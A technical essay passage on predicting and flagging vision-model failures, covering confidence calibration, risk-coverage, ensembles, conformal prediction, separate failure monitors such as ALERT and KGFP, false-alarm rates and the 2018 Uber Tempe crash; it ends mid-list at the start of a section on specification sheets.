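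Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested on several networks whether temperature scaling helps confidence scores sort right answers from wrong ones. They measured sorting by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that is useless for sorting gets 50%, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets 100%. Temperature scaling made the sorting slightly worse. Even when they gave it an unfair advantage by choosing the best temperature on the test pictures themselves, the improvement was negligible.

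Some methods that calibrate a network during training did more harm to the sorting of correct answers from errors. Label smoothing trains a network towards a target somewhat below 1 for the correct class. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of the collection, it reduced the AUROC from 90.8% to 81.9%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered the AUROC to 86.9%. Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods reduce overconfidence partly by making the network less sure of its correct answers, whose scores then overlap more with those of the errors. But focal loss, which gives more weight to hard training pictures, reduced the same network's ECE to 1.6% and barely affected its sorting.

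For example, a classifier that is right on 80% of pictures and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Users can learn its overall error rate from these scores, but they can't use them to identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction uses the ranking of the confidence scores. The model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps leaving the picture to a person. Coverage is the share of pictures it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

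Here are ten invented pictures in order of confidence. In each row, the last two columns give coverage and risk if the threshold admits that picture and all those above it.

| Picture | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.92 | right | 50% | 20% |
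| 6 | 0.88 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Without a threshold, the classifier gets three of ten pictures wrong. A threshold of 0.75 leaves seven answers with one error, which roughly halves the risk. Increasing the threshold to 0.90 raises the risk to one error in five answers, because it removes two correct answers but keeps the error on picture 3. To remove that error, the user has to set the threshold above 0.97, which leaves 80% of the pictures unanswered.

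A perfect score would have ranked all seven right answers above the three wrong ones, giving 70% coverage at zero risk. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap. If a is the accuracy without abstention and c is the coverage, the best possible accuracy on the answered pictures is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. At 70% coverage in the example, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 6/7, so the gap is about 0.14.

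Averaging the risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The simple average of the last column is 0.19, and it would be 0.06 if the same ten answers were ranked perfectly. AURC falls when a model makes fewer errors and when it ranks its errors lower in confidence.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to several causes. Some pictures are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would sometimes get them wrong. The network may be too weak for the task, the scores may rank wrong answers above right ones, and the test may contain too few pictures to measure accurately. Imperfect training widens the gap further, and so does distribution shift, in which the pictures in use differ from those in training. Better scores can close only the part of the gap that comes from ranking errors.

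### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble changes how pictures rank by confidence because it combines the predictions of several networks. An engineer trains the same design several times, commonly five, starting from different random parameters each time. Each network computes softmax probabilities for a new picture, and the program averages them across the networks for each class. The class with the highest average becomes the answer, and that average becomes its confidence.

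Suppose the five networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.96, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20 for the Pomeranian, an average of 0.68, and all five give 0.97 for a photograph of an actual cat. Ranked by confidence, the first network alone would put the wrong answer above the right one, but the ensemble puts it far below. Adjusting the first network's temperature could not have done the same job, because it adds no information from the other four networks.

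In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap more than any other method they compared. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. In their survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) also report that studies have repeatedly found strong results for ensembles.

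An ensemble takes five times as much computation to train and run. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that needs less computation, runs a single network many times on the same picture, with a different random part switched off each time, and averages the results. Rahman and colleagues mention an experiment in a driving simulator in which a measure of uncertainty about the network itself was a promising indicator of an approaching crash.

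Both methods depend on disagreement. If all five networks learned from the same pictures that sofas go with cats, all five may confidently label the Pomeranian a cat, and their average confidence will be high too. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks often share their errors, so ensembles are worst at flagging the systematic errors that shortcut learning produces.

### Conformal prediction and what it guarantees

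Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. It works with any classifier, however opaque, because it uses only the outputs. In its simplest version, an engineer goes through these steps:

1. Set aside n labelled pictures that the network has not trained on, and choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.1.
2. For each of these pictures, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A large value means the network did badly.
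3. Sort the n values from small to large and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new picture, output every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 pictures and α = 0.1, q is the 90th value. If q is 0.7, the program outputs every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For a picture with probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.38 for "dog" and 0.07 for "fox", it outputs the set "cat or dog", and the size of the set warns the user that the prediction is uncertain.

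The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction requires that the new picture and the pictures set aside are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. It does not require the network to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor network produces large sets of possible labels.

The probability in this guarantee is an average over new pictures and over the choice of pictures set aside, so it is not guaranteed for each picture or each kind of picture. Suppose a camera takes 900 photographs by day and 100 at night. The sets might contain the correct class for 882 of the day photographs and only 18 of the night ones. That is 900 out of 1,000, which meets the 90% guarantee, but someone who uses the camera only at night gets a set without the correct class about four times in five. If the share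 of night photographs rises after the engineer has computed q, the guarantee no longer holds even on average.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the one-class sets by themselves, although users will probably trust them most. Out of 1,000 pictures, 500 might get a single class, with 90 misses, and the other 500 a larger set, with 10 misses. The overall rate is again 90%, but the single-class answers are right only 82% of the time. The Pomeranian with 0.997 for "cat" is one of the single-class misses. No other class comes near 0.3, so the program outputs "cat" alone, with no warning. Conformal prediction limits the overall rate of misses but doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

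### The comparison by Jaeger and colleagues

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the plain softmax score, but they have usually tested each against a few other methods, either on pictures much like those in training or only on pictures of entirely new things. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a large comparison of methods from four separate fields. They judged each method by AURC, because all of them are meant to reduce the number of silent failures.

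The classifiers learned from six collections: photographs from wildlife cameras, microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON), a regrouped part of ImageNet (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and house numbers from street photographs (SVHN). Jaeger and colleagues then tested them on new pictures of the same kind and on several kinds of shift:

- With corruption, the pictures are the same but degraded, in 15 ways and at five levels of severity.
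- In a sub-class shift, the classes stay the same but their members or origin are new, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape or tissue from another hospital.
- In a new-class shift, the correct label is not on the classifier's list at all. The new object can be a near relation, such as a meerkat shown to a classifier of apes and bears, or something remote, such as a house number.

Besides the plain softmax score, the methods included several versions of Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per picture, the largest logit before softmax, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Three other methods trained the network to produce a separate confidence value. The comparison did not include deep ensembles, so it doesn't show how they would have performed.

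None of the methods beat the softmax score across the whole range. Either the softmax score or its average over dropout runs was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. All three methods with a trained confidence value did worse outside the settings their inventors had proposed them for. ConfidNet, for instance, had an average risk of 14.3% on ordinary wildlife pictures, compared with 6.2% for the softmax score. It did better than the softmax score in some tests, such as on tissue images from familiar hospitals, where its average risk was 0.5% compared with 1.0%.

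For new classes, the distance measure and the largest logit often did better, as expected if softmax discards the overall size of the logits. When a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, was trained on house numbers, the distance measure reduced the average risk on digits left out of training from 14.7% to 12.4%. On ordinary wildlife pictures, it raised the risk from 8.6% to 18.8%. An engineer who chooses a score for its performance on new classes may therefore make more common errors harder to catch.

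Part of the apparent progress came from how researchers measured it. The ConfidNet paper reported that ConfidNet sorted answers better than the dropout average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout average scored better on AURC, which reflects both sorting and accuracy. A method can look good at detecting failures because it leaves the classifier with more failures that are easy to detect.

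Softmax beats the alternatives, but it still does much worse on unfamiliar pictures. On BREEDS, the average risk of the plain score rose from 0.8% on familiar pictures to 17.5% on unfamiliar sub-classes with the older kind of network, and from 0.2% to 10.5% with the vision transformer. Some of this increase comes from the larger number of errors, but Rabanser and Papernot, who allowed for accuracy, also found that the gap widened as shifts became more severe. In their tests on corrupted pictures and on tissue from another hospital, abstention no longer isolated the easy cases. A temperature or threshold chosen on familiar pictures is not guaranteed to work on such material, and the scores may look as reassuring as before.

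### Boxes, pixels and confidence in words

These results concern classifiers, which give every picture a score. A detector scores individual boxes instead. When a classifier abstains, someone knows that the picture needs attention, but when a detector drops a low-scoring box, users see no sign that an object might be there. Well-calibrated scores can therefore help users decide which "cat" boxes to distrust, but not find where the detector missed a cat. To flag possible misses, a developer would have to keep some weak boxes and mark them as uncertain, which would cause many false alarms because detectors discard thousands of candidates per picture.

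Segmentation models, which label every pixel, avoid this difficulty because each pixel has a score. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) examined how well uncertainty can be used to choose which pixels a model should leave to someone else. With Monte Carlo dropout, the sorting measure was 0.722, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Temperature scaling left it at 0.722 and slightly raised the calibration error, from 0.035 to 0.043, since the scores were already nearly calibrated. A hospital that deferred the most uncertain tenth of the pixels would have deferred the same ones with or without temperature scaling.

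A vision-language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it uses softmax to give each possible next token a probability. The probabilities of the tokens in the answer provide one measure of confidence. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, and a reply such as "I am 90% sure that this is a cat" provides another measure, known as stated or verbalised confidence.

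The confidence a model expresses in its text need not match the probability it assigns to its answer. If it outputs "cat, 90% sure", it generates the "90%" token by token like the rest of the text, and no step in the arithmetic copies the number from the probability of "cat". The model may have learned from its training when people write "90% sure", which need not match how often its own answers are right. Token probabilities can also mislead, because a model may divide its probability among "cat", "kitten" and "tabby" and so appear unsure, although all three would be correct. Many users of commercial systems see only the text, not these probabilities.

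Researchers can test the confidence a model states in the same way as a softmax score, by checking whether answers given with "90%" are right nine times in ten and whether wrong answers get lower numbers. Coarse numbers especially hurt performance on the second test. If a model states 95% for 80 pictures out of 100 and 90% for the rest, a user can only accept all the answers, the 80 rated 95%, or none. Rabanser and Papernot make the same objection to a calibration method that rounds scores into a few bins, because it discards the order within each bin and makes the choice among tied answers random.

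The probability shifts in the *FREAK* experiments suggest that a model's probabilities may sometimes contain a warning that its wording lacks. This is a reason to give users access to the probabilities, but it doesn't yet show that a threshold on them would separate right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot use ordinary classifiers in their main experiments and leave large general-purpose models and open-ended text mostly to future work.

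### Confident errors on familiar pictures

Confidence scores work poorly on unfamiliar images, which is a serious limitation, but a defender of the scores can answer that engineers should detect such images separately. A harder objection to answer is that networks also make confident errors on images just like those they were trained on, where calibration is good and the conformal guarantee holds.

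Zhu and colleagues measured how many such errors get through when the confidence threshold is set to keep 95% of the right answers. With a 110-layer network, 45% of the wrong answers also passed the threshold on CIFAR-10, and 66% did on CIFAR-100. If the CIFAR-10 network made 60 errors in 1,000 pictures, 27 of them would reach the user without a warning, and about 47 correct answers would be rejected. These were plain softmax scores from networks of an older design, but the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so distribution shift cannot explain the result.

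One reply is that some of these ties and overlaps are artefacts of how computers store numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, logit leads of 20 and 30 both yield a confidence of exactly 1, so confidence can't be used to rank the two answers. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the vision transformer. Storing the numbers in 64 bits raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% without any change to the network, because the logits already contained the information that the rounding had removed. The rounding made little difference with the older kind of network.

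Other researchers change how the network is trained. Zhu and colleagues looked for "flat minima", parameter settings where small changes barely affect the network's performance. They reasoned that correct answers should then have a wider margin over incorrect ones, and reported that combining two techniques for finding such settings improved both sorting and calibration. This supports the claim that confident errors result partly from how deep networks are trained and are not unavoidable.

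*Having Second Thoughts?* (Lee and Vijayan, 2024) proposes checking a classifier's answer by classifying part of the image again. After the classifier names an object, a separate program searches the image for a region that fits the name. The classifier then labels that region alone, and the system accepts the original answer only if the two labels match. If a sofa caused the label "cat", cropping out the sofa may expose the error. Cutting out the object's exact outline may work better than a rectangular crop when the misleading pixels lie inside the object's box, as with the cat that a detector labelled a zebra.

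The second look caught about half of a set of natural adversarial examples, unaltered photographs that researchers had collected because they fool many classifiers. That is a fair result on such difficult pictures, but the other half produced no warning. The check also rejects many correct answers. In one test with a small network, the original and second labels agreed on only 74% of ordinary pictures, and the version that cut out the exact outline lowered accuracy by roughly ten percentage points or more. When the error comes from the animal itself, as with a Pomeranian whose face the network mistakes for a cat's, the crop may well get the same wrong label.

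A defender of this view can also fall back on the error rate. If the risk at the chosen threshold is 1% on pictures like those in use, the user knows that one in a hundred accepted answers will be wrong, which may be enough warning for sorting holiday photographs or counting animals. But this is a weaker promise than the view first made. The original complaint was that users don't know when the system will fail, and the error rate doesn't tell them which accepted answers are wrong.

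Researchers can test how many of those errors a better score could still catch. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second program to estimate, for each picture, whether the model's answer is right. If the second program cannot improve on the model's own confidence, the order of the scores is already close to the best available. If it can, the pictures or the network's internal features contain a warning that the confidence score leaves out. In their experiments, only ensembles and a method that revises doubtful training labels predicted their own errors reliably. A separate predictor still improved on the plain softmax score.

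## The view that a separate system should predict the failure

Engineers can build a second program that estimates whether a vision model's answer is right. They can use it to test the model's own scores, and they can also run it beside the model to warn people before they act on a bad output. To train it, they run the model on images with known answers, record which ones it gets wrong, and teach the second program to predict those errors.

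The case for a monitor starts from the finding that networks' errors are systematic. If a detector keeps missing the same kinds of cat, a program trained on thousands of its misses may learn the pattern, even if nobody can describe it. The program can do this without any explanation of how the detector works. It is also better suited than the detector to judging whether an output is right, because that is the only task it is trained for.

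In their survey of run-time monitoring, Rahman and colleagues add that a robot's good test score is little evidence of how well it will perform in the places where it later works, and nobody supplies the correct labels there. A monitor could detect poor performance in such places and hand control to a person or to a less capable but safer system.

### How ALERT works

ALERT, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2014, is a simple version of the idea. An engineer sets it up as follows.

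1. Run the vision system on a set of images with known answers and record how well it did on each, for example the share of pixels it labelled correctly.
2. Convert each image into a list of numbers with 14 general-purpose descriptors, which measure such things as colour, texture, the directions of edges and the layout of the scene.
3. Train a standard learning program, a support vector machine, to predict the recorded accuracy from those numbers.
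4. For a new image, compute the descriptors and predict the accuracy. If the prediction is low, raise a warning.

A separate failure predictor lets a robot reject a bad frame without running the vision system on it, whereas a confidence score is available only after the system has run.

Zhang and colleagues argue that being able to predict a vision system's errors doesn't always let its designers remove them, because knowing that an output is wrong often reveals little about the right one. If ALERT predicts that a robot's map of grass and asphalt will be poor, the prediction doesn't show which pixels to change. Some vision systems also involve no training, so there is no obvious way to build the extra information into them. The argument is weaker for a classifier with only two answers, since a "yes" that is known to be wrong is a "no". For such classifiers, ALERT can at best pick out images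 on which neither answer can be trusted, such as a black-and-white photograph given to a classifier for the colour red.

### Two ways to score a failure predictor

Zhang and colleagues introduced two measures. The first is a curve of accuracy against declaration rate, the share of images for which the vision system gives an answer. (One sentence in their paper defines the rate the other way round, but in their results a rate of 1 means always answering.) The curve is equivalent to a risk-coverage curve, with ALERT's prediction in place of the confidence score. A useless predictor gives a flat line.

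The other measure, the risk-averse metric, gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts C points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for no answer. In the main tests, C is 0.5.

Suppose a system is right on 65 of 100 images. If it always answers, it earns 65 − 0.5 × 35 = 47.5 points. Now let ALERT hold back 30 images, of which 20 would have been wrong. The system gives 55 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and again earns 47.5. Two thirds of the warnings were justified, and they gained nothing. In general, holding back an image saves C points if the answer was wrong and loses 1 point if it was right, so a warning pays only when

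P(wrong | warning) > 1 / (1 + C)

Warnings have to be justified more than two thirds of the time when C is 0.5, but only one time in ten when C is 9.

### What ALERT predicted

The three main applications were segmentation, vanishing points and image memorability. One segmentation system labelled every pixel of a ground robot's pictures as one of eight materials or objects, and another labelled everyday photographs using 20 categories. The vanishing-point system worked on 301 indoor scenes. The memorability system estimated how likely people were to remember each of 2,222 photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained ALERT on half the images in each collection and tested it on the rest.

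ALERT predicted failure better than chance in every application. For the systems that estimate a room's geometry, many of the pictures it flagged had the ceiling outside the frame, which made one of the main directions hard to see. The vision systems' built-in signals often predicted failure better than ALERT did, but adding the two together worked better than either alone. The image therefore contains some information about coming errors that the system's own score lacks. ALERT helped less with memorability, where the vision system already used many of the same descriptors. This fits the reply to the objection above, since a monitor helps more when it uses information that the vision system does not use.

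Zhang and colleagues report that ALERT let the vision systems earn up to seven times as many points on the risk-averse metric. This is impossible in the setting they describe, where 65% of images count as correct. There, a system that always answers would earn 0.475 points per image, and one with a perfect alarm would earn 0.65, which is 1.37 times as much. A sevenfold gain would require a system that is right on about 37% of images or fewer.

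A more informative result is the range of C over which ALERT beat both always answering and never answering. Across six tests, the widest range ran from 0.14 to 9 and the narrowest from 0.41 to 0.67. Below the range, the penalty for a mistake is so small that the system may as well always answer, and above it, an undetected mistake is penalized so heavily that the system should never answer. Missing a pedestrian surely does more harm than nine correct answers do good, so by this measure none of the ALERTs in these tests was accurate enough for pedestrian detection.

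ALERT was more useful when its warnings went to another program. In one experiment, a program used 85 separate attribute classifiers to recognise animals it had never seen from descriptions such as "striped, four legs". ALERT flagged the classifiers to ignore for each picture, about 12 on average. Recognition improved on this collection of pictures and on three others, of faces, scenes and objects. ALERT's only inputs here were the classifiers' outputs, so the gain came entirely from learning when those outputs tend to be wrong.

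### Warnings for drones and cars

Later researchers replaced the hand-made descriptors with deep networks and used the warnings on moving machines. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used a monitor on a small drone that flew through a forest with a single forward camera. The drone's vision system estimated the distances to the trees and sorted 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long, into safe and unsafe. To avoid labelling training data by hand, Daftry and colleagues added a pair of stereo cameras, treated their distance measurements as correct, and recorded how many paths the single-camera system had sorted correctly. The monitor learned to predict this number from the current frame and the motion between recent frames.

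When the monitor's failure score rose above 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds or until the pictures became more reliable. It flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in, significantly further than without the monitor. The monitor scored only the current frame, so it gave no fixed lead time. The drone took a little over three seconds to fly a planned path at 1.5 metres per second, so an alarm could give at most about that much warning of a collision on the path.

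In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a monitor to predict a driving network's failures up to two seconds ahead. The network computed a speed and a steering angle from video, and they counted a failure whenever either differed from the human driver's choice by more than a set amount. They divided their Swiss recordings into three parts, for training the driving network, training the monitor and testing both. The monitor needed separate training recordings because a network makes unusually few errors on its own training data, so a monitor trained on the same data would predict too few failures.

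Hecker and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person drove during the quarter of the time that the monitor rated most hazardous. This improved safety by 19% under their strictest definition of failure and 154% under their loosest, compared with handing over at regular intervals. The monitor also outperformed an uncertainty measure from Monte Carlo dropout. However, no driver had to respond to an alarm in this test, and every handover counted as a success because human driving was the standard of correctness. Many of the failures occurred at intersections, partly because the network had no information about where the driver wanted to go. Such failures, like turning left when the driver turned right, are not necessarily dangerous.

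### Monitors that read the detector's features

ALERT and its successors for drones predict failure from the input alone. A monitor can also use the vision model's internal values, even if no person can interpret them. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, noticed that when a detector misses a traffic sign, part of its internal feature maps is usually still active at the sign's location. They wrote a program to find active regions where the detector had reported nothing, and trained a small classifier to separate missed signs from the rest.

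They set this monitor to catch 80% of the missed signs in a Belgian collection, and 90% of its alarms were genuine. For an outside classifier similar to ALERT, which examined only the pixels of the boxes that the detector had discarded, the figure was 49%. In simulated fog, the figures were 76.5% and 26%. Lowering the detector's threshold would not have solved the problem. The detector missed 25% of signs in clear weather and 60% in fog, and to get back to 25% in fog it would have had to output every candidate box. So the vision model can stay closed to people, but a monitor with access to its features may do much better than one without.

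Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), a monitor for the detector YOLOv8, goes further by comparing the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose network trained on unlabelled images. The two networks process each image in parallel. KGFP covers only one kind of error, in which YOLOv8 misses a person. It appears in CVF's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (2026), a list of workshop papers from a large computer vision conference.

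1. YOLOv8 looks for objects as usual, and KGFP copies feature maps from three of its levels, which capture detail at different sizes.
2. DINO converts the same image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture.
3. Small trained networks convert the feature maps into one list of 64 numbers and the embedding into another, so that both are directions in the same 64-dimensional space.
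4. KGFP computes the angle between the two directions. If it is wider than a threshold, KGFP raises an alarm and rejects the image.

For two lists a and b, the angle θ follows from

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. With two numbers per list instead of 64, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.96 and an angle of about 16 degrees. Replace the second list with (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine is 0 and the angle 90 degrees.

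The small networks learn from images labelled "safe" if YOLOv8 found everyone in them and "unsafe" if it missed at least one person. Training moves the two directions closer together on safe images and farther apart on unsafe ones. KGFP's developers think DINO helps because its embedding reflects details that often accompany a miss, such as a partly hidden body, an unusual pose or odd lighting.

### How much KGFP's gate achieves

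On photographs from COCO, YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people. The developers set KGFP's threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5% of the safe images. In the images KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people.

YOLOv8 found no additional person in this test. The figure rose because KGFP removed images with many misses, so its value depends on how much it removed. The 5% limits only the rejection of safe images and puts no cap on the total. The number of rejected images depends on how many images were unsafe and how many of those KGFP caught, but the two recall figures set a minimum for the people in them. If the accepted images contain a share s of all the people, and YOLOv8 found a share r of those in the rejected images, then

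0.643 = 0.845 s + r (1 − s)

Even if YOLOv8 found nobody in the rejected images (r = 0), s is only 0.76, so the gate set aside images containing at least 24% of the people. If YOLOv8 found half of the people in the rejected images, which seems more realistic, those images contained about 59% of all the people. Crowded images probably account for much of this, because missing one face among thirty makes an image unsafe. A car in a busy street would need another way to detect people before it could discard such frames.

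Rejection alone does not explain the result, though, because a gate that rejected images at random would leave recall at 64.3% on average. Three established methods for detecting unfamiliar images, which the developers adapted as gates, reached only 65.1% to 65.5%, so unfamiliar images evidently do not cause most misses on COCO. These methods were trained only on safe images. A fairer comparison is a monitor trained on the same safe and unsafe labels as KGFP but with DINO's embedding alone, which reached 69.1%. Most of KGFP's advantage therefore comes from combining DINO with the detector's own features. The angle between the two lists matters much less, since a version that compared them with an ordinary small network instead reached 83.7%.

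The benefit shrank on COCO-O, which contains people and objects in six unfamiliar styles or conditions, including paintings, sketches and bad weather. YOLOv8's average recall, the share of people it found, was 29.1% on these images. It rose to 34.2% on the images that KGFP accepted, compared with 32.8% on those accepted by the best older method. On sketches, an older method did better than KGFP, with 34.1% to 29.5%. In bad weather, KGFP raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%. The developers conclude that KGFP achieves 85% recall on both familiar and novel images, but their own average contradicts this, since YOLOv8 still missed about two out of three people in the unfamiliar images that KGFP accepted.

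### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a fairly accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms if the vision model seldom fails. If a model fails on 2% of 1,000 images, a monitor that catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images will produce 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector failed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
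| Detector was right | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about 25%, are genuine. If b is the share of images on which the detector fails, d the share of failures that the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, then

P(failure | alarm) = d b / (d b + f (1 − b))

The share of alarms that are genuine falls as the detector improves. If the detector fails on 0.2% of images and the monitor stays the same, about 3% of alarms are genuine. For the same reason, the 90% in the traffic-sign study would not carry over to a better detector. The detector in that study missed a quarter of the signs even in clear weather, so there were many real misses to find.

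Whether it is good enough for 25% of alarms to be correct depends on how disruptive an alarm is. It is good enough for a robot that can wait for the next frame. The robot skips 65 frames in 1,000, and the failure rate on the rest falls from 2% to 0.4%. By the rule from the risk-averse metric, the alarms are worth acting on once the penalty for a failure is more than about three times the reward for a right answer.

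A person would find the same monitor nearly unusable. Hecker and colleagues' driving network made four decisions a second. At that rate, a 5% false alarm rate produces about 700 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds on average, though they would come in bunches because neighbouring frames look alike. Reducing them to one an hour would require a false alarm rate of about 0.007%. A developer can achieve that by raising the threshold, but the monitor would then miss more failures.

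### What an alarm is worth to a supervisor

A warning also has to arrive while the supervisor can still act. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. According to the NTSB's summary, the road was dry and lit by street lights, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

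The car's radar detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her soon afterwards, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. But the system could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and there was none nearby. For five seconds it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, reports that the system started tracking her afresh with each change, so it failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

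None of this reached the operator. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Fortune (2018), states that "the system is not designed to alert the operator", although the company relied on her to intervene. The car sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before the impact, to signal that it had begun to slow down, according to Streetsblog California (2019). At 40 miles an hour, a car covers less than four metres in that time. The operator had been watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2018). She braked one second after the collision.

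A monitor could use evidence such as five seconds of changing labels for one object. One group of methods in Rahman and colleagues' survey looks for such inconsistencies, such as an object that a detector finds in one frame and loses in the next. An alarm on the second or third change of label would have given the operator several seconds' warning. A two-second warning, like the one Hecker and colleagues trained for, might not have been enough, because the operator braked about 1.2 seconds after the alarm that did sound. If she had taken as long to react to a two-second warning, she would have had 0.8 seconds of braking, too little to stop any car from 40 miles an hour. This estimate is rough, since the collision itself may have prompted her to brake.

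The crash is imperfect evidence about vision models. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), the system combined radar, lidar and a camera, so nobody can attribute the changing labels to the camera alone. A monitor was also only one possible remedy. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If that is true, correcting the main system would have helped more than any alarm.

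The case does show how fear of unnecessary interventions can weaken a safeguard. Uber built the test car on a Volvo that came with automatic emergency braking, but switched that system off in autonomous mode to reduce "erratic behavior". Uber might also have switched off a monitor that sounded at every change of label, if the labels of harmless objects changed often.

Hecker and colleagues also observe that a driver who may have to take over at any moment must keep watching the road, which is hard when nothing happens for long stretches and gets harder as the automation improves. Their monitor's alarms came without explanations, and the researchers themselves found it hard to work out why it had marked some scenes as hazardous. They expected that a brief explanation, such as "road getting too narrow", would make alarms less confusing to a driver.

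### When the monitor fails

In the table above, the detector fails on four images without an alarm. These failures may be more dangerous than they would be without a monitor if people come to assume that the detector is right whenever the monitor raises no alarm.

A monitor trained on past failures is likely to miss new kinds of failure. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Daftry and colleagues aimed to cover unfamiliar images too, and their monitor flagged open ground, which was absent from its training data. KGFP's developers claim it has built-in protection because the angle should widen when either network receives something unfamiliar. Their measurements support this only in part, since KGFP's AUROC for sorting safe images from unsafe ones was 92.9% on COCO but 80.3% on COCO-O.

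Adding a second monitor can catch more failures, but it can also raise more false alarms. Suppose both monitors have the same error rates, their errors are unrelated, and either can raise the alarm. Together they miss 0.8 failures per 1,000 images instead of 4, but false alarms rise from 49 to about 96. The assumption of unrelated errors is optimistic, since networks tend to fail on the same pictures. A second monitor that learned from the same failures as the first would probably miss many of the same cases.

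Checks that compare two sources are more likely to be independent. The survey by Rahman and colleagues describes systems that compare a detector's output for the left and right cameras of a stereo pair, or a network's map of the road with the surface that a lidar measures. These checks don't need a collection of past failures, but they miss an error that appears in both sources, such as when a detector overlooks the same person in both camera images.

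The monitors in most of these studies are themselves networks that people cannot interpret. Daftry and colleagues acknowledged this, and looked through the frames their monitor had flagged during a flight to get some idea of what it had learned. They recognised overexposed pictures and sudden rotations, as well as the open ground. They had already needed a rough list of such failures before the flight, because the drone's escape manoeuvres had to produce better pictures than the ones that set off the alarm. They designed the manoeuvres by hand around the failure modes they knew, and excluded rotation because it was one of them.

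## The view that failure modes should be found and described in advance

Some researchers think that every user of a vision system should have a list of its known failures, like the list on which Daftry and colleagues based their drone's escape manoeuvres. A person who knows that a face recogniser does badly on blurred or side-on faces can see that a photograph is blurred and doubt the answer before it appears. The system doesn't have to give a warning, and the person doesn't need to know how the network works.

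A list of failure modes can help people choose and use a system, and it can also show a developer which kinds of picture to collect more of. To make such a list, errors must fall into groups that people can describe in words. Different networks make very similar errors, which is evidence that the groups exist. It isn't evidence that people can describe them, since the pictures on which networks fail might share something that has no name.

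### How a program writes a specification sheet

Developers often look for patterns by browsing through a model's errors, which becomes impractical with many thousands of images. Bansal and colleagues automated the search in 2014 to produce their specification sheets. They used two classifiers, one for photographs of 60 celebrities and one for 37 animal species, with low average accuracies of 55% and 40% respectively. They described the pictures using 73 attributes of faces, such as bangs, and 85 attributes of animals, such as hooves.

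1. Run the classifier on labelled pictures that it did not train on, and separate the mistakes from the correct answers.
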